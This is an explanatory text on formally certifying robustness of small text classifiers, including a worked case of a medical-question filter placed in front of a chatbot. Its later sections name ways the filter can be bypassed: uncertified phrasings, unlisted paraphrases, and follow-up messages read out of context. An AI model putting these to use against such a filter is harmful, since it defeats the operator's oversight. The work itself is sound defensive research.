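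The last column counts rewordings in all the boxes, including boxes that no tool could verify. If the rewordings were spread evenly across the boxes, about 25% of the medical ones would lie in a verified box of the best network. The rewordings also come from the same kinds of edit that shaped the boxes, so messages from real users may fall outside the boxes more often.

A verified box can also contain a sentence with the wrong meaning. For example, when the chat model Vicuna rephrased a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, it produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about identity. If the encoder places that sentence in a verified box, the certificate guarantees that the classifier will mislabel it. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting the embedding error, which is the share of boxes that contain a sentence from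 another class.

Two annotators checked 290 pairs of original and reworded sentences to see how often rewording changed the correct label. For Vicuna's rewordings of the robot questions, one annotator found a changed label in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. For typos and simple word edits, the figures were about 1% and 5%. These numbers are rough because there were only 50 Vicuna rewordings per dataset and the annotators agreed poorly on labels. Still, free paraphrases, which substitution lists leave out, seem to be the hardest rewordings to include safely.

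### Insertions, deletions and changes of word order

The growth-bound papers keep sentence length and word order fixed. LipsLev and ARC cover some other edits, and parts of the sensitivity argument would extend to those edits too.

For a text CNN, inserting a word is a local change. With windows of five words, it removes at most four old windows and adds at most five new ones. All the others keep their values, and max-pooling ignores where they are. A verifier could therefore bound the new windows, using the worst allowed word at each place, and combine them with the surviving ones. (In a review already at the 512-word limit, the insertion also pushes the last word out.)

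Inserting a word into an LSTM's input changes the state at that point, but the original and altered runs process the same words afterward. The recursion over cells can therefore start from the difference between the two states, without adding further word changes. Whether the final bound is tight enough depends on how fast the bounds grow from cell to cell.

Swapping two neighbouring words keeps the text the same length, so the derivative bounds apply directly if their domain contains both orders. But each swapped position moves by the distance between two unrelated words. Yang and colleagues measured an average distance of 8.54 between GloVe vectors, 17 times the substitution radius of 0.5, so the bounds would certify few swaps.

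These edits also need their own lists of allowed changes, because inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Casadio and colleagues left negation out of their medical edits for this reason, since a knee that hurts when straightened is a different complaint from one that doesn't. For deletions, keeping the label unchanged may not be the right requirement. Their survey describes 2020 work in which Welbl and colleagues instead verified that a model does not become more confident as words are deleted.

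### From the proof to the running program

A proof assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. In single precision, each operation has a relative error of up to about $6\times10^{-8}$. A filter of width 5 adds up 1,500 products, so its output can be off by about 0.00009 times the sum of their absolute values. If that sum is 10, the error can reach 0.0009. Careful verification accounts for these errors before comparing the margin with the bound.

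Coding errors can do far more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined Leino, Wang and Fredrikson's 2021 certifier for image classifiers. They repeatedly halved the weights of a digit classifier's second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. As in the earlier rescaling example, this leaves the classifier's behaviour essentially unchanged, but the program reported much smaller Lipschitz constants and a certified accuracy of 98.42% for changes of Euclidean length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues then found successful attacks within that distance on 8,682 of the certified images.

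The cause was a common safeguard against division by zero, in which the program added $10^{-9}$ to a vector's length before dividing by it. When the length was much smaller than $10^{-9}$, the resulting vector was much shorter than the intended length of 1, which made the estimated constant too small. A separate error made the program certify, at any distance, every input whose scores were all equal, although such a tie lies on the decision boundary.

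Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal statement of what it should do. Their certifier uses the product of layer norms described earlier to bound how much each margin can change.

Whether that limit is sound depends on how the program computes the norms. Leino and colleagues used the power method, which repeatedly multiplies a vector $v$ by $A^\top A$ and measures how much the matrix $A$ stretches the result. This approaches the norm from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which replaces the matrix $A$ by $A^\top A$ at each round. After $n$ rounds, they take the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, then undo the rounds with a $2^n$-th root, which gives a value that is never below the true norm.

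The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has norm 2. Starting the power method from the vector $(1,1)$, the two methods give these values:

| Rounds | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

If the power method starts from $(0,1)$, it stays at 1 forever.

Dafny checked that the code's norm bounds are never too small, that their products limit the margins, and that a positive answer implies robustness. The proof takes as axioms the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and two other textbook facts: the norm of $A$ is the square root of the norm of $A^\top A$, and it is at most the square root of the sum of the squared entries of $A$. The result also depends on Dafny and its compiler being correct.

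The certifier computes with exact fractions, so its own arithmetic has no rounding errors. But the proof applies to a network that computes with exact numbers, and a deployed network uses floating-point numbers. Tobler and colleagues leave that gap to future work.

The verified program handles fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it was tested only on images. Adding biases should be easy, since they cancel when one compares two inputs. A digit classifier trained for certification had a certified accuracy of 95.40% at a distance of 0.3, only 0.01 percentage points below the figure from the unverified program. For small colour photographs, certified accuracy was 35.95% at a distance of 0.141, and computing the Lipschitz bounds took 19 hours. After that, each output takes about 8 milliseconds to check.

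Verifying the program does not tighten the norm product, so the certifier works well mainly on networks trained to keep that product small. It cannot certify an LSTM or a text CNN with max-pooling. A similar program for a ReLU text CNN might be simpler to verify, because the window-wise bound needs only addition, multiplication, absolute values and maxima, which can be computed exactly with fractions, and no square roots. A program for an LSTM would also need proven bounds on the values of the sigmoid and tanh.

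Competitions provide a weaker check on many more tools. In the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, each tool must prove that a property holds throughout a region or find a counterexample. Its safeNLP benchmark uses boxes from the robot and medical filters. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports times from about 0.1 to 11 seconds for two safeNLP problems without a counterexample, numbers 1045 and 1046.

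When one tool finds a valid counterexample, any other tool that reported a proof must be wrong. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) use crosses to mark penalties on several safeNLP problems that have a counterexample. A tool receives a penalty on such a problem if it reports a proof or returns an invalid counterexample. Some of the problems are also hard although they are small. In 2025, three tools solved problem 319 and four have no result for it.

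These times are weak evidence about LSTMs and CNNs that classify long reviews, because a safeNLP network has only 30 inputs and no gates or pooling. Its counterexamples are also points in the encoder's space, so they may not correspond to any sentence.

### Why transformers are harder

Most current language systems use transformers, which connect words through attention instead of a chain of recurrent cells. For each word, dot-product attention takes the dot product of that word's query vector with every word's key vector. It turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1 and outputs the weighted average of the words' value vectors. This operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the inputs can be arbitrarily large.

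A sentence of three words with one number each is enough to show this. Let the numbers be $x$, $R$ and $-R$, and let each word's query, key and value all equal its number. The output for the first word is

$$
y(x)=\frac{x\,e^{x^2}+R\,e^{Rx}-R\,e^{-Rx}}{e^{x^2}+e^{Rx}+e^{-Rx}},\qquad y'(0)=\frac{1+2R^2}{3}.
$$

The slope at zero is 1 for $R=1$, 67 for $R=10$ and 6,667 for $R=100$, so no single constant bounds the slope for every $R$. At $x=0$ the words $R$ and $-R$ have equal weights, and a small change in $x$ shifts weight from one to the other. A larger $R$ makes the weights shift faster and moves the average farther for the same shift, so the slope grows with the square of $R$.

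A text model takes its word vectors from a finite table, so its inputs are bounded and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on them. But this constant can be very large, and a bound that multiplies the constants of many layers gets looser with each layer. Researchers have designed transformers that are Lipschitz continuous by construction. Luo reviews these designs alongside other changes to network architecture.

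A growth bound for a transformer classifier has to include the derivatives of the transformer's output with respect to its input vectors. In the BERT experiment of Bouri and Saoud, the matrix $M$ covers only the small network that takes BERT's output as input. The experiment does not provide a matrix $J$ that bounds the absolute values of BERT's derivatives. With such a $J$, the chain rule would give $MJ$ as a growth bound matrix for the whole classifier.

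Suppose, for example, that no entry of $M$ exceeds 0.002 and that replacing a word changes its vector by 8.66, summing the absolute changes across its entries. Without an encoder, each feature changes by at most 0.017. With BERT as the encoder, if the replacement changes all 200 word vectors in a review by 8.66 each, the limit rises to 3.46.

Running BERT on each altered sentence would show how far its vectors move, but it would also make the bound unnecessary, because feeding those vectors to the small upper network gives the label directly. A bound is useful only if it covers BERT without running every altered sentence through it.

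The filters of Casadio and colleagues have the same limitation. Their largest encoder has 2.7 billion parameters, but the proofs cover only the small network after it. Whether a new sentence falls inside a verified box depends on the unverified encoder.

Their survey of work up to 2023 gives the approximate size of the networks that each kind of method had certified:

| Kind of method | Networks | Parameters | Guarantee |
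|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | LSTMs, CNNs, small attention networks | $10^5$ | deterministic |
| Linear bounds and zonotopes | transformers, for small regions around word vectors | $10^6$ | deterministic |
| Randomised smoothing | transformers, for changes to words | $10^9$ | statistical, for the vote |

The largest network in the survey classified film opinions and news topics. Its certificates allowed a 5% error probability, so up to about one text in twenty could receive an invalid certificate. These results all concern classification, where there is a fixed list of labels to compare, so they do not cover the open-ended answers of a chat model.

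### A small filter in front of a chatbot

Suppose a company puts a small text CNN in front of a chatbot. If the CNN labels a message medical, the product sends a fixed reply that refers the user to a doctor. Otherwise the message goes to the chat model. Casadio and colleagues' results show why a company might want a separate filter. They instructed Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023, to refuse medical questions, and it recognised them with an F1 score of 64%, a measure that reflects both missed questions and false alarms. A small classifier trained for the task reached 94%. Newer chat models may well do better than Vicuna.

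A user asks, "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" Suppose the CNN labels this message medical, and a sound certificate covers the message's substitution set. Together with the routing rule, which is a few lines of ordinary code, the certificate guarantees that the product will not send this message or any listed variant of it to the chat model, provided that the program carries out the certified calculation.

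That condition applies to every step before the CNN. A spelling corrector might turn a listed substitute into a word outside the set, and a different rule for splitting text into words could change the number of vectors. The company therefore has to include these steps in the proof or ensure that they leave listed variants unchanged.

Here is how far the certificate supports other claims that the company might want to make:

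| Claim | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The CNN labels this message and every listed variant medical. | yes | This is what the certificate proves. |
| The deployed product does the same. | with conditions | The text processing and weights must match, and the proof must allow for rounding. |
| The filter also catches "Can I drink on these tablets?" | no | This paraphrase is outside the substitution set. |
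| Every message labelled medical is medical. | no | The certificate does not check whether a label is correct. |
| The filter catches at least 80% of future medical messages, together with all their listed variants. | with enough data | This needs a random sample of medical messages and their certificates. |
| Nobody can get a medical question past the filter. | no | An attacker can start from a message that has no certificate. |
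| The chatbot never gives medical advice. | no | The filter may miss questions, and the chat model may volunteer advice in other conversations. |

To test the 80% claim, the company could draw 1,000 medical messages at random from its traffic. If the CNN labels 840 of them medical with a certificate, Hoeffding's inequality puts the rate for all its medical traffic at 80.1% or more with 95% probability, under the same conditions as before. But an attacker can concentrate on the other 16% instead of choosing messages at random.

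In this product, a certificate is useful only for medical messages the filter catches. If the CNN wrongly labels a medical question as non-medical, a certificate for that label proves that every listed variant gets past the filter too. Casadio and colleagues likewise verify only the class the filter is meant to catch, and accept that some harmless questions will get the fixed reply.

Conversations also limit what a certificate establishes. After a question about painkillers, a user might write "And with wine?", which looks like a question about food when read alone. If the filter classifies each message separately, a certificate for the first message does not apply to the second. If it classifies the whole conversation, the company needs new certificates for these longer inputs.

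The certificates also no longer apply once the company retrains the CNN, because each one holds for a single set of weights. Recomputing them takes little time for a small CNN, so the company can do it before every release and hold back a version whose certified accuracy has fallen.
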